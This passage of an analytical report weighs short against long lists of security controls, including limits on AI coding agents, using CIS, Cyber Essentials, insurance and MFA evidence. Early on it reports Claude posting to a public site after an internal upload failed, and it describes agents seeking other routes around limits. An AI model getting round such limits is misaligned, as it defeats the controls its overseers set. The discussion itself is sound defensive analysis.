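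Criminals who send the same malicious email to a million firms are closer to the first case, and a spy who wants one firm's secrets is closer to the second. An agent that overreaches may not be hostile, but like the spy, it can keep trying. In the incident at Anthropic, Claude turned to a public site after its upload to an internal drive failed. Coverage figures will therefore overstate the protection against an agent that looks for another route whenever a limit stops it.

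The first group is also much larger than the set of six limits the software firm is considering instead of 150 rules. It contains 56 safeguards, more than a third of the CIS list. Six of average value would cover only about 8% of techniques, although the best six would surely cover more.

What counts as one safeguard is also fairly arbitrary. CIS found that the most effective safeguard against the top five attack types was number 4.1, establishing and maintaining a secure configuration process. In practice, this can mean applying long lists of recommended settings, such as the CIS Benchmarks, so the most valuable item on the short list can itself involve many separate rules. The firm's first limit is similarly ambiguous because it includes a list of approved addresses.

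### Five controls against 200 flaws

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, has a much shorter list. An organisation needs five controls to get a certificate: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection, and patch management (installing vendors' fixes promptly). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, explains their origin in *Cyber Essentials decade*: its predecessor investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of the five would have stopped the attacks from progressing. Others proposed many more controls during the scheme's design. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the designers asked whether each would make a tangible difference, and recognised that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

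Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015) tested the five controls on paper in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, a study funded by the UK government. They randomly selected 200 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) from public lists for 2013 and 2014 and judged whether the controls would stop an attack on each one.

| Judgement | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | 131 | 65.5% |
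| Partly mitigated | 61 | 30.5% |
| Not mitigated | 8 | 4% |

In 59 of the 61 partial cases, the organisation stays exposed until the vendor releases a fix. The other two depend on blocking dangerous websites and avoiding a vulnerable browser.

Such and colleagues also modelled the networks of four small firms and reported that the controls mitigated more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that applied to them. The study is better known for this higher figure, which includes partial mitigation. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned, repeats the 99% without mentioning the partial mitigation. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) instead cites the 131 out of 200, which is the better figure for full protection.

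Even the lower figure is impressive for five controls, but it applies only to remote attacks with ready-made tools. The study excluded insiders, targeted attacks, people with physical access and social engineering (tricking staff into helping). *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, the peer-reviewed version by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, likewise concluded that the controls seem to work well against the threats they were designed for. A coding agent that misuses its permissions is more like an insider than a remote attacker, so the study provides little evidence about that risk.

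Patching may also protect less than it did in 2015. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports data from the security company Rapid7. At that speed, a firm that installs fixes once a month can be exposed for weeks after attacks begin. Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency still considers many of its long-standing recommendations critical against hackers who use AI.

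### Do firms with these controls suffer less?

Insurance claims are a closer measure of actual harm. DSIT cites a finding from 2022 data that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. The government's page *Cyber Essentials scheme* now gives a figure of 92%. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a government speaker used that figure to argue that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security.

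The low claim rate among certificate holders doesn't prove that the five controls protect them, because careful firms are more likely to get a certificate and also less likely to suffer an attack. DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders, who thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluators acknowledged that these organisations may have been more inclined towards security from the start. 76% of the holders said they had taken precautions beyond the five controls, so their low claim rate partly reflects those extra precautions.

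Selection alone could produce a large difference in claims between certified and uncertified firms. Suppose the certificate has no effect, careful firms make a claim in 1% of years, and careless firms in 10%. If 90% of certified firms and 20% of the others are careful, the claim rates are 1.9% and 8.2%, so certified firms make 77% fewer claims.

If the five controls had no effect, an 80% gap would require some firms to have at least five times the risk of others for unrelated reasons, such as general carelessness, and a 92% gap would require more than twelve times the risk. Differences that large seem unlikely, so the controls probably do prevent some claims, but the published figures can't show how many.

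Firms that certify at someone else's request provide better evidence of the controls' effect than firms that volunteer, because volunteers may already be more careful. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a large wealth management company that asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, a version of the certification with outside testing. Security incidents fell by around 80%. However, the account is promotional and has no comparison group, and the company may have made other changes at the same time.

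DSIT's survey also gives a little evidence for a fixed core, because it suggests that an organisation can work through a comprehensive framework and still miss some of the basics. The survey included 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, a broad international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials technical controls.

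Insurers can also compare individual controls. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021 with firms' answers to a security questionnaire. For each control, it divided the chance of an incident among firms without the control by the chance among firms with it. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control had incidents twice as often.

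| Control | Ratio | Firms that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces and restores secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Test phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

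The top result fits CIS's finding about secure configuration. It concerns software that enforces settings and restores them if someone changes them, so it is better evidence for enforcement than for a short list. But 96% of firms have such software, so the comparison is with the other 4%, which probably neglect many other security measures too. Marsh McLennan examined each control separately and warns that the controls are correlated in practice.

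The two patching rows also suggest a selection effect. The one-week target for "high-severity" flaws has a higher ratio than the row for "critical" flaws, even though critical flaws are more severe. Perhaps firms that set such a demanding target are unusually diligent about everything.

Selection can also hide a benefit. Marsh McLennan studied multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. The ratio was 1.25 for firms that required it for all remote logins, 0.85 for those that required it for administrator accounts, and 0.84 for those that required it for their most sensitive data. The two ratios below 1 may mean that firms facing more attacks adopt the extra check first, rather than that it makes incidents more likely. Firms that required it in all three places had a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that the control works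 only when a firm applies it broadly. If so, the firm should worry less about how many limits it has than about teams that are exempt from them.

The broker's later work supports the same conclusion but has the same weakness. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms that plan for what to do after a breach have fewer breach-related claims. Firms that regularly rehearse their response were 13% less likely to have a material incident, although a response plan cannot keep an attacker out. A fast response might stop a small intrusion from becoming a claim, or careful firms might rehearse more. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) adds that adoption of the main controls has risen sharply, and that Marsh now distinguishes firms by how well they deploy and maintain them.

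None of these studies compares organisations that have only CIS's first 56 safeguards with organisations that have all 153. The outcome data make it likely that basic controls help, but they don't show whether the other 97 safeguards add as little as they are supposed to.

### The CIS guide for AI agents

On 20 April 2026, CIS (2026) announced three companion guides that extend its controls to language models, agents, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. CIS wrote them with Astrix Security and Cequence Security, which have a commercial interest in securing agents.

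CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) explains how to apply the existing safeguards in version 8.1 of the CIS Controls to agents. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* says that safeguards for inventories, secure configuration, identity, logging and vulnerability management apply directly to AI systems, although firms have to allow for new risks such as prompt injection.

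The additions concern what an agent may do. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* lists these among the guide's recommendations:

- an approved list of tools, with narrow permissions and an access check on every tool call
- mandatory human approval for high-impact actions
- a full record of what the agent did
- access controls on the agent's memory, and checks on what it stores there, because planted text can change its later behaviour
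- a layer of software that checks each proposed action by fixed rules before it runs

The software firm's limits on network addresses, folders and keys follow the same principle as the first item. The second item depends on people reading what they approve. The hospital studies give reason to doubt that they do, though CIS asks for approval only when the stakes are high.

Astrix Security's *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* says that organisations can use the tiered Implementation Groups to tailor the guidance and need not do everything at once. It recommends starting with an inventory of models, agents, connections and credentials, because a firm cannot restrict an agent that it does not know about. Counting coverage undervalues preparatory safeguards like this one. However, CIS originally sorted its groups by cost and difficulty in ordinary IT, and the cheapest safeguards there may not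 be the cheapest or most useful for agents.

CIS presents the guide as expert advice and gives no outcome data. There appears to be no study of whether organisations that follow it have fewer incidents with agents, and no comparable coverage curve for agents. The closest is Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance*, which identifies 42 CIS safeguards as relevant to agents. Microsoft's governance toolkit fully addresses 28 of them, partly addresses 10 and does not address 4. These figures measure how well one product matches a list of safeguards, not what share of harmful actions the product or the safeguards would stop.

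A real curve would need a list of the ways agents cause harm, including overreach without any attacker, and a test of which limits stop each one. It should also weight each harm by its frequency and severity, which CIS's percentages do not. The software firm could start with its own records, much as the designers of Cyber Essentials started with real attacks. For each incident or near miss, it could note whether any of the six limits would have stopped the agent and, if not, which extra rule would have.

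## Which security controls do organisations adopt?

Coverage figures like CIS's hold only if an organisation has put every listed safeguard in place, and most organisations have not. How much of a list they apply seems to depend more on who has to do the work than on the list's length. The evidence comes mainly from long configuration guides, which administrators apply themselves, and a single login check that large platforms switch on for everyone.

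### Hundreds of settings for one product

CIS publishes two sets of security advice, the CIS Controls and the CIS Benchmarks. The Controls apply to a whole organisation, and one of their 153 safeguards is to establish a process for configuring systems securely. The Benchmarks supply the detail for that safeguard. Each Benchmark covers a single product, such as Windows 10, the web server NGINX or Amazon's cloud, and lists the settings that make it safer.

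A Benchmark consists of recommendations, which administrators usually call rules. Each rule names a setting and the value it should have. For instance, rule 1.1.4 in the Windows 10 Benchmark sets the minimum password length to 14 characters. The edition for Windows 10 version 1909 has 507 rules.

CIS assigns every recommendation to at least one profile, and an organisation picks the profile that suits it. IBM's *What are CIS Benchmarks?* describes Level 1 as basic settings that are fairly easy to apply and have little effect on the business. Level 2 is for high-security environments and takes more planning to avoid disrupting work. A third profile follows the US Department of Defense's configuration standards.

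The CIS Benchmarks are a good example of a comprehensive rule set. Customers and regulators sometimes insist on them, but CIS itself cannot make anyone apply them, and an organisation can drop or change any rule that does not suit it.

### How many of the rules do organisations follow?

A scanner can check a computer against a Benchmark and report the share of rules that pass. That share means little unless we know how many rules pass by default. In *Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides*, Stöckle, Grobauer and Pretschner (2020) checked Microsoft products in their default configuration against more than 2,000 rules. The pass rate ranged from 0% to 27% and averaged 17.7%.

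Ubuntu Linux starts with a much higher pass rate than Windows. *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which an Ubuntu server passed 57.8% of Level 1 checks before hardening (tightening a system's settings) and 67.1% afterwards. A 50% pass rate would therefore imply a good deal of hardening on Windows but none on Ubuntu.

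Only companies that sell security products seem to have large samples of live cloud accounts. One of them, Qualys, scanned more than 50 million cloud assets in April 2023 and found that half of the CIS Benchmark checks failed on average (Qualys, 2023). Enterprise Security Tech's *Report Reveals Alarming Cloud Misconfiguration and Exposed Assets* gives failure rates of 34% for Amazon, 57% for Microsoft Azure and 60% for Google Cloud. The overall figure matches the simple average of these three rates, so it probably isn't weighted by how many assets each provider hosts. A year later, Qualys' *TotalCloud Insights* (2024) covered only database settings and reported more failures.

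| Share of checks passed | Amazon | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live accounts, CIS Benchmarks (Qualys, 2023) | 66% | 43% | 40% |
| Live databases (Qualys, 2024) | 43% | 38% | 4% |

Amazon's customers passed the most checks in both sets of scans, and Google Cloud's customers passed the fewest. Qualys attributes the gaps to users' expertise, but the providers' default settings could explain them just as well.

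Academic work on the cloud covers code rather than running systems. In *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*, Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023) scanned 812 open-source projects that use Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from written descriptions. They found that projects for Amazon and Azure mostly passed the rules against writing passwords into code, and attributed this partly to the cloud services' default settings. The same projects most often neglected encryption of stored data.

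A failed security check does not always indicate a danger. SC Media reports, based on Qualys data, that 99% of Azure disks lacked either encryption or customer-managed keys. A disk that Microsoft encrypts with its own keys would presumably fail this check, although a thief still could not read it.

Scanners also make mistakes. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) tests scanners for Kubernetes, a system that runs software in containers, by planting known faults in configuration files and counting how many each scanner finds. A scanner that implements only a few checks will miss most faults and give a badly configured system a good score. Scanners also report failures on correctly configured systems. *Hardening with Scapolite* (Stöckle, Grobauer and colleagues, 2022) describes how testers at Siemens disabled a setting exactly as the written rule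 required, but CIS's own scanner reported a failure because its check required the setting to be left alone.

These pass rates don't show what administrators decided. An organisation may pass a rule because the vendor chose the setting, or fail one because it considered and rejected it. The best evidence of deliberate avoidance covers only two municipalities in southern Germany. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues, 2023) reports that both had a configuration guide, but their systems met only 12% and 35% of its rules. The lower figure is below the average for unhardened Microsoft products, although the two figures may be based on different guides. The municipalities explained that they had many kinds of system, needed them to stay available, and did not want to risk breaking them.

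### Why administrators leave rules out

The municipalities' fear is reasonable, but very few rules justify it. When Stöckle and colleagues applied a CIS guide to a test system at Siemens, they had to leave out 9 of 500 rules. The other 98% did no harm, but nobody knows in advance which rules to leave out.

If a default Windows server fails about 410 rules, its administrator has to decide whether each rule addresses a real threat to that server and whether it will block something the server needs to do. Stöckle and colleagues estimate that this takes more than six hours at one minute per decision. With two decisions per rule, it would take about 14 hours. A minute is also optimistic, because a decision can require knowledge of every program on the machine.

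The alternative is to apply all the rules and then look for the ones that break something. There are about five billion billion ways to choose 9 rules from 500, and although nobody would try them all, Stöckle and colleagues expect even a practical search to take far longer than judging the rules one by one. Administrators therefore tend to apply only the rules they are certain about, or none, and the organisation loses the protection of hundreds of harmless rules because a few would break something.

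The Siemens figure gives a rough idea of what the software firm can expect. If 9 in 500 rules break something, independently of one another, the chance that at least one rule causes trouble is

1 − (491/500)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of rules. That is about 10% for six rules and 93% for 150. With the long list, the firm should plan on breakages and on having a quick way to find the rule responsible. As with wrongful stops, the calculation flatters the six limits, since some of them are much broader than an average setting.

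Software can help find the rules that stop a function from working. Nobody can test every combination of 507 rules, so Stöckle and colleagues generated 305 combinations that together cover every on/off pattern for any four rules. They applied each combination to a virtual machine and tested whether a particular function still worked. They then used a decision tree, a simple statistical model, to identify the rules that separated the failures from the successes.

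Stöckle and colleagues tried the method on a short script that creates a user account and deletes it again. After 12 hours, it had found the single rule that broke the script, which set a six-character password when the rule required 14. They estimate that 30 rented cloud machines could do the work in two hours for about $3. But somebody has to write automatic tests for everything that must keep working, and they report that most organisations have no such tests for their older systems. They also suggest that a couple of essential rules might be enough for good security on a given system, with the rest of the guide adding little. This idea, which they did not test, is close to the case for a minimal set.

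Even a company that is keen to apply the guides has a lot to do. Stöckle and colleagues describe how staff adapt the public guide to their own systems, write scripts that apply and check it, test the scripts, and start again when a new edition appears. By 2020 the US Defense Information Systems Agency, which publishes similar guides, had reached version 18 of its guide for Windows 10. Staff also have to test a separate version for each combination of sensitivity level and role. Three levels and two roles, client and server, make six versions, and Siemens has a scheme that in theory allows 27 levels. Some rules cut the connection to the test machine, so the testers keep a list of rules to skip.

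In Stöckle and colleagues' experience, almost nobody can use a public guide without changing something. Their software could turn 83% of the Windows rules into working settings automatically, and 96% with a little manual effort. This removes much of the typing, but people still have to decide on exceptions. AI agents could presumably now do more of the reading and testing, which would make a long list of rules less work to maintain than it was when they wrote.

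Some administrators also don't understand the rules they apply. Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Paranoia to Compliance*, read 316 questions about hardening posted on Stack Exchange help sites between 2017 and 2023. Sixty were about guidelines and benchmarks, including 32 about the CIS Benchmarks. One administrator asked why the guides recommended disabling a feature that connects shared folders "unless it is necessary", and what to use instead. Another could not find a file they were meant to edit, because a newer version of the operating system no longer had it.

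Busch and colleagues conclude that operators often follow such guides blindly to comply with a standard and then run into errors. The sample leaves out people who managed without posting a question, so it cannot show how common this is. The finding still suggests another weakness of pass rates, since an administrator who applies a rule without understanding it raises the score but may not notice what the rule has broken.

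### One control, switched on for everyone

Microsoft began offering multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, to organisations in 2014, but for years few of them used it. Miller (2025), an analyst who follows the company, reports that fewer than 2% of monthly users had MFA when Microsoft first offered it to all its business customers. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020) gave 9% as Microsoft's most optimistic measurement, despite the company's efforts to promote MFA.

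In October 2019 Microsoft stopped relying on persuasion. It started switching on a package called security defaults for each new tenant, its word for an organisation's account. The package has three parts:

- Every user must register for MFA.
- Microsoft asks for the second factor mostly when someone uses a new device or app, and more often for important roles and tasks.
- Old programs that cannot handle MFA may no longer log in.

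Organisations that want more flexibility can write their own policies in Conditional Access, such as a rule that checks whether a device meets company standards. They cannot use Conditional Access and the defaults at the same time. Weinert advises anyone who needs exceptions, for instance for an emergency administrator account, to turn off the defaults and use Conditional Access.

Of the first 65,000 or so organisations with security defaults, only a few hundred opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that the defaults protected more than 30 million organisations and announced that Microsoft would extend them to older tenants that had never changed their security settings. Administrators of those tenants could postpone the change for 14 days or refuse it. Microsoft now says that it has enabled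 the defaults for 20 million customers on free tenants and that 94% have kept them.

By February 2022, Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification, its name for multi-factor authentication (MFA), and had required over 2 million YouTube creators to use it (Kim, 2022, *Making you safer with 2SV*).

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, made two-factor authentication compulsory for contributors. It announced the policy in May 2022 in *Software security starts with the developer* and spent much of the following year on research and design. *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) set out a rollout to one group of users at a time, starting on 13 March 2023. *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled.

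| | Uptake | Compromised accounts | Support requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: on by default, organisations may opt out | From about 9% of users before the change to 94% of free tenants keeping the default | 80% less compromise than among all organisations | None given |
| Google: automatic enrolment | Over 150 million people enrolled | 50% fewer | None given |
| GitHub: compulsory for chosen groups | Nearly 95% of those required; up 54% among all active contributors | None given | Down by a third |

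GitHub's 54% is a relative increase, so if 20% of active contributors had a second factor before, about 31% would have one afterwards. The requirement left out many people who only comment on other people's work, so adoption across the whole site could still be far from complete.

### Did compulsory MFA prevent break-ins?

All the figures on compromised accounts come from the companies that run the schemes, and none comes from an experiment. Microsoft's 80% figure compares organisations on security defaults with its customers as a whole. The former are newer and probably smaller, and a firm with five accounts has fewer chances to lose one than a firm with 5,000. Weinert does not say whether he counted per organisation or per account. Security defaults also block old login methods, a step Microsoft had separately linked to a 67% lower risk of compromise, so the difference cannot all be due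 to MFA.

Weinert also says that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts do not have MFA. Readers can easily take this to mean that MFA prevents 99.9% of break-ins, as Weinert's earlier post in fact claimed. It doesn't follow, because most accounts lacked MFA anyway. Suppose 9% of all accounts have it but only 0.1% of hacked accounts do. The risk for an account with MFA, as a fraction of the risk for one without, is then

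(0.1 / 9) / (99.9 / 91) ≈ 0.01

or a reduction of 99%. If only 2% of accounts have MFA, the same statistic implies a reduction of 95%. Both are large effects, but people who choose MFA are probably more careful in other ways too.

Google's figure of 50% is much lower, and may be a better guide to what happens when a company enrols people who didn't ask to be enrolled. Google already blocked many suspicious logins, so there were fewer left for the second factor to stop. However, it is unclear what the 50% is measured against. Kim describes a decrease among the enrolled users, which suggests a before-and-after comparison, while 9to5Google reports that Google compared them with people who were not enrolled.

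The burden on users is harder to establish. At GitHub, support requests about two-factor login fell by a third even as more people used it, and account recovery requests that needed significant staff work fell by 54%. The company credits its preparation, which included redesigning the set-up process, encouraging people to register more than one method, and asking them to test their login after 28 days. It says this test helped a quarter of users to fix a mistake or replace a lost factor before they locked themselves out. However, people who give up on an account may never contact support, so a fall in requests does not rule out a rise in abandoned accounts.

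Microsoft's experience with personal accounts, such as those for Xbox and Hotmail, also suggests that the extra step doesn't have to lock people out. According to Weinert, the share of people who could recover a lost password without help rose from under 20% in 2014 to over 90% in 2019, after the company made them register a second factor. A registered phone gives people another way to prove who they are. But neither Microsoft's nor Google's announcement gives the number of people who lost access because of the new requirement.

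### A short list that nobody has to follow

Cyber Essentials, the British scheme with five controls, is about as short as a general security standard can be. It is voluntary for most firms, and most do not use it. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses, including 155 large ones, between August and December 2025. Only 17% of all the businesses surveyed had heard of the scheme.

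| Share of UK businesses that report | All | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Adhering to Cyber Essentials | 5% | 35% |
| Adhering to Cyber Essentials Plus, with outside testing | 2% | 12% |
| Having controls in all five areas | 24% | 70% |
| Requiring two-factor login for their network or applications | 47% | 90% |

At most about one in five businesses with all five kinds of control has the certificate, so counting certificates greatly understates adoption of the controls. Still, only 24% of businesses have all five, down from 29% in 2020/2021, which is low for such basic measures. Patching probably holds the figure down, since full coverage of even a short list requires managing its hardest item. Only 34% of businesses have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, while 81% have up-to-date malware protection and 74% have network firewalls.

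Certification rose in a year from 3% to 5% of all businesses and from 21% to 35% of large ones. Computer Weekly reports that 30% of businesses were certified, up from 23%, in the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which re-interviews organisations over time. These figures are higher probably because the survey's sample contains larger organisations.

Pressure from customers and insurers may explain much of the growth in Cyber Essentials certification. The share of large businesses that require the certificate from their suppliers rose from 10% to 26% in the same year. A small technology firm told interviewers that it was considering certification "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity said that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it.

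Some organisations cannot meet even five requirements. A large manufacturer said its machines depend on old software that would not comply. One charity said its structure did not fit the scheme and found CIS's guidance more practical, so a longer list with room for adjustment can suit an organisation better than a short one.

### Is the list short, or does someone else apply it?

The 50% pass rate for CIS Benchmarks is a share of checks, while GitHub's 95% is a share of people, so comparing them doesn't show that organisations adopt short lists and neglect long ones. An organisation that passes half the Windows rules has made far more changes than a developer who registers a phone.

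Even short requirements can have low uptake, as Cyber Essentials does and as MFA did while it was optional. A long list can reach everyone if the vendor applies it. A default Windows machine already meets 17.7% of the CIS rules on average, which would be about 90 rules for the Windows 10 Benchmark, so millions of organisations follow these rules without having read them.

Comparing MFA uptake before and after Microsoft switched it on for customers best isolates the effect of a default, because the control was the same in both periods. Uptake was below 10% when customers had to turn it on themselves, and nearly all the free customers who got it automatically have kept it. Other platforms had gaps too. In the Qualys scans of April 2023, 44% of people with a password for Amazon's cloud console had no MFA.

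These successes do not show that any mandatory control would work as well. MFA was a mature technology with a large benefit, and Microsoft had used it on personal accounts for years before it imposed anything on organisations. Platforms are also unlikely to make a control compulsory if trials go badly, so the well-known examples are probably ones that worked. The software firm's six limits have no such record. The firm could prepare as GitHub did, by running each limit in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, then enforcing it for one team at a time.

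The platforms also began with the easier cases. When Microsoft extended security defaults to existing customers, it started with those that used neither old login methods nor Conditional Access. The low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence about organisations with awkward systems, like the manufacturer with the old machines.

Adoption also depends on power over the user. GitHub can make a second factor a condition of contributing, and most developers cannot easily take their work elsewhere. CIS cannot compel anyone in this way. The software firm has the same kind of power over its agents as GitHub has over developers, because it controls the harness and the servers on which they work, so it can enforce a long list of rules as well as a short one. The stronger argument for keeping the compulsory part short is the one from Siemens, that each added rule is another chance to break something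 and somebody has to deal with the exceptions.

Microsoft's results could also justify a weaker measure than the six limits, namely good defaults that teams can change. Administrators can switch security defaults off, but 94% of free customers leave them on. To justify limits that nobody may change, a firm needs other evidence, such as the finding that doctors mostly overrode hospital hard stops once these became optional.

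A Microsoft customer that needs a single exception has to turn off security defaults entirely and rebuild the protection in Conditional Access, and may rebuild it badly. If the firm does allow exceptions, it should avoid this problem. It could let a team apply for an exception to one limit, such as access to an extra network address, while the other five stay in force.

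## When do developers accept checks, and when do they work around them?

Developers who dislike a limit may work around it. At the software firm, an engineer whose agent is not allowed to release software can release it from a personal account, and one whose agent cannot open a customer file can copy the file into the project folder. The firm is then less protected than it thinks, even though the limit works as designed. Research on office workers' security habits and on tools that check code for faults gives some idea of when people accept a control and when they try to work around it.

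### A limited budget of effort

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of complying against the benefit they expected for themselves and the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people follow security practices only up to a certain point, after which compliance falls. They called this limited willingness the compliance budget, and advised companies to manage it like a financial budget and use it where compliance matters most.

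Sasse's *Designing for the Human Element in Security* lists mental effort, delays, failed attempts and having to restart a task among the burdens of security measures. These burdens add up across tasks, and how large they seem to people matters more than the measured time. Her examples include spending 30 minutes a day logging in, and creating four passwords a year for systems used only once or twice. People coped by reusing passwords, emailing copies of restricted documents, and using gadgets that jiggle the mouse so that the screen never locks. Some instead gave up useful work, such as answering email from home.

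If this is right, a trivial rule does harm even when people obey it, because it uses up effort they will need for a more important rule. That favours a short list, but only of the rules that people notice. A sandbox that stops an agent writing outside its folder may require no effort from developers for months, while a single rule requiring a written justification for every new package could exhaust their patience in a week.

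Seventeen interviews can show how people think about security, but not how large the budget is, and it probably isn't fixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The User Is Not the Enemy*, the point at which people stop complying depends on the organisation's culture, how visible its monitoring is and how consistent its sanctions are.

Larger sets of interviews support the general idea. A statement for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, describes interviews with about 100 employees in each of two large organisations. When official rules were unworkable, employees devised their own compromise between security and getting the job done, which the researchers called "shadow security". *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employees' reasons for not complying, also points to the conflict between security and productive work.

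### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, the average loss is 0.1 hours per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow every day wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

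Herley made a similar comparison for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He put direct losses in the US at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If everyone spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses.

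Each piece of advice may do some good, but Herley thinks the amount of advice keeps growing because the people who write it don't account for users' time. One US government site offered 51 tips, each leading to at least a full page of text.

The argument is weaker inside a company. Herley's users had little to gain from taking care because banks refunded most victims of online fraud, but a software firm pays for both the wasted time and the damage. An average based on past losses can leave out a rare disaster, such as the deletion of a production database. Companies may also cut too much as well as too little. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), an interview study in the German software industry, reports that the cost of security can lead firms to reduce or postpone it.

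The firm can still do Herley's calculation for its own checks. If each wrongful stop wastes ten minutes, the 60 or so a month from the six limits waste 10 hours, and the 1,500 from the 150 rules waste 250. The longer list is worth having only if it prevents at least 240 hours' worth of extra damage a month. The firm can also make the rules more accurate or the stops quicker to resolve. If it cut each rule's false-block rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and the delay to four minutes, the 150 rules would waste 10 hours a month, the same as the six limits.

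### Why developers neglect tools they consider useful

Static analysis tools look for faults in code without running it. Companies can count how many reported faults developers fix, so these tools provide better data on acceptance than interviews about security policies.

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All of them thought the tools were beneficial, but most had complaints.

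| Topic | Developers with something good to say | Developers with something bad to say |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 10 | 19 |
| Configuring the tool | 3 | 17 |
| Fit with the way they work | 7 | 15 |
| Output, including false alarms and sheer volume | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |

The number of warnings was part of the problem. One developer said a tool produced so many that he gave up as soon as he looked at them. But some developers said false alarms and long lists would bother them less if the tool presented its results better. The most common difficulty was that tools reported a fault without offering a good way to fix it.

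The table counts how many people raised a topic, not how much it mattered to them, and 16 of the 20 worked at one large company. Still, it suggests that a configurable library has a drawback. Developers wanted to adjust the rules, but some could not find the settings, and others hesitated to turn a warning off completely because they might forget to turn it back on.

### The same warnings at a better moment

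Facebook made the clearest comparison of timing, largely without planning to. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how the company first ran a tool called Infer every night on its Android app's code. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

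The team then had Infer comment during code review, when a colleague reads a proposed change before it is merged into the shared code. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and the rate of false reports stayed the same. Developers explained that a report from the nightly list forced them to drop their current task and recall another one, and that it might concern code they had never worked on.

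The move to code review changed the timing of Infer's reports, but it also meant that Infer by default reported only faults introduced by the new change, and sent them to the person who had just written it. The older faults were in code that already worked well enough to use, so they may have mattered less. The exact size of the improvement is also uncertain because the first batch had only 20 to 30 faults.

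*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports similar evidence from a survey of developers who had met the same kinds of error at different stages. Developers considered 74% of the errors real problems when these stopped their code from compiling, but only 21% when they learned of them in code already in use. The same complication applies here, because testing and review had probably already caught the more serious errors in the code in use.

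Real faults aren't always worth fixing later. During a company-wide effort in 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from an older tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%.

Approval by people outside a team also comes late, usually after the work is finished. In 2019, DORA, a research programme on software delivery now part of Google, used its annual survey to compare organisations and found that those requiring a manager or an outside board to approve significant changes delivered software more slowly. It found no evidence that their changes failed less often. The survey cannot prove that approval caused the delays, since organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to require it. DORA recommended review by colleagues during development, supported by automated checks.

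### What counts as a false alarm?

Sadowski and colleagues count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. This definition includes correct warnings that nobody understands but excludes mistaken ones that prompt somebody to tidy the code.

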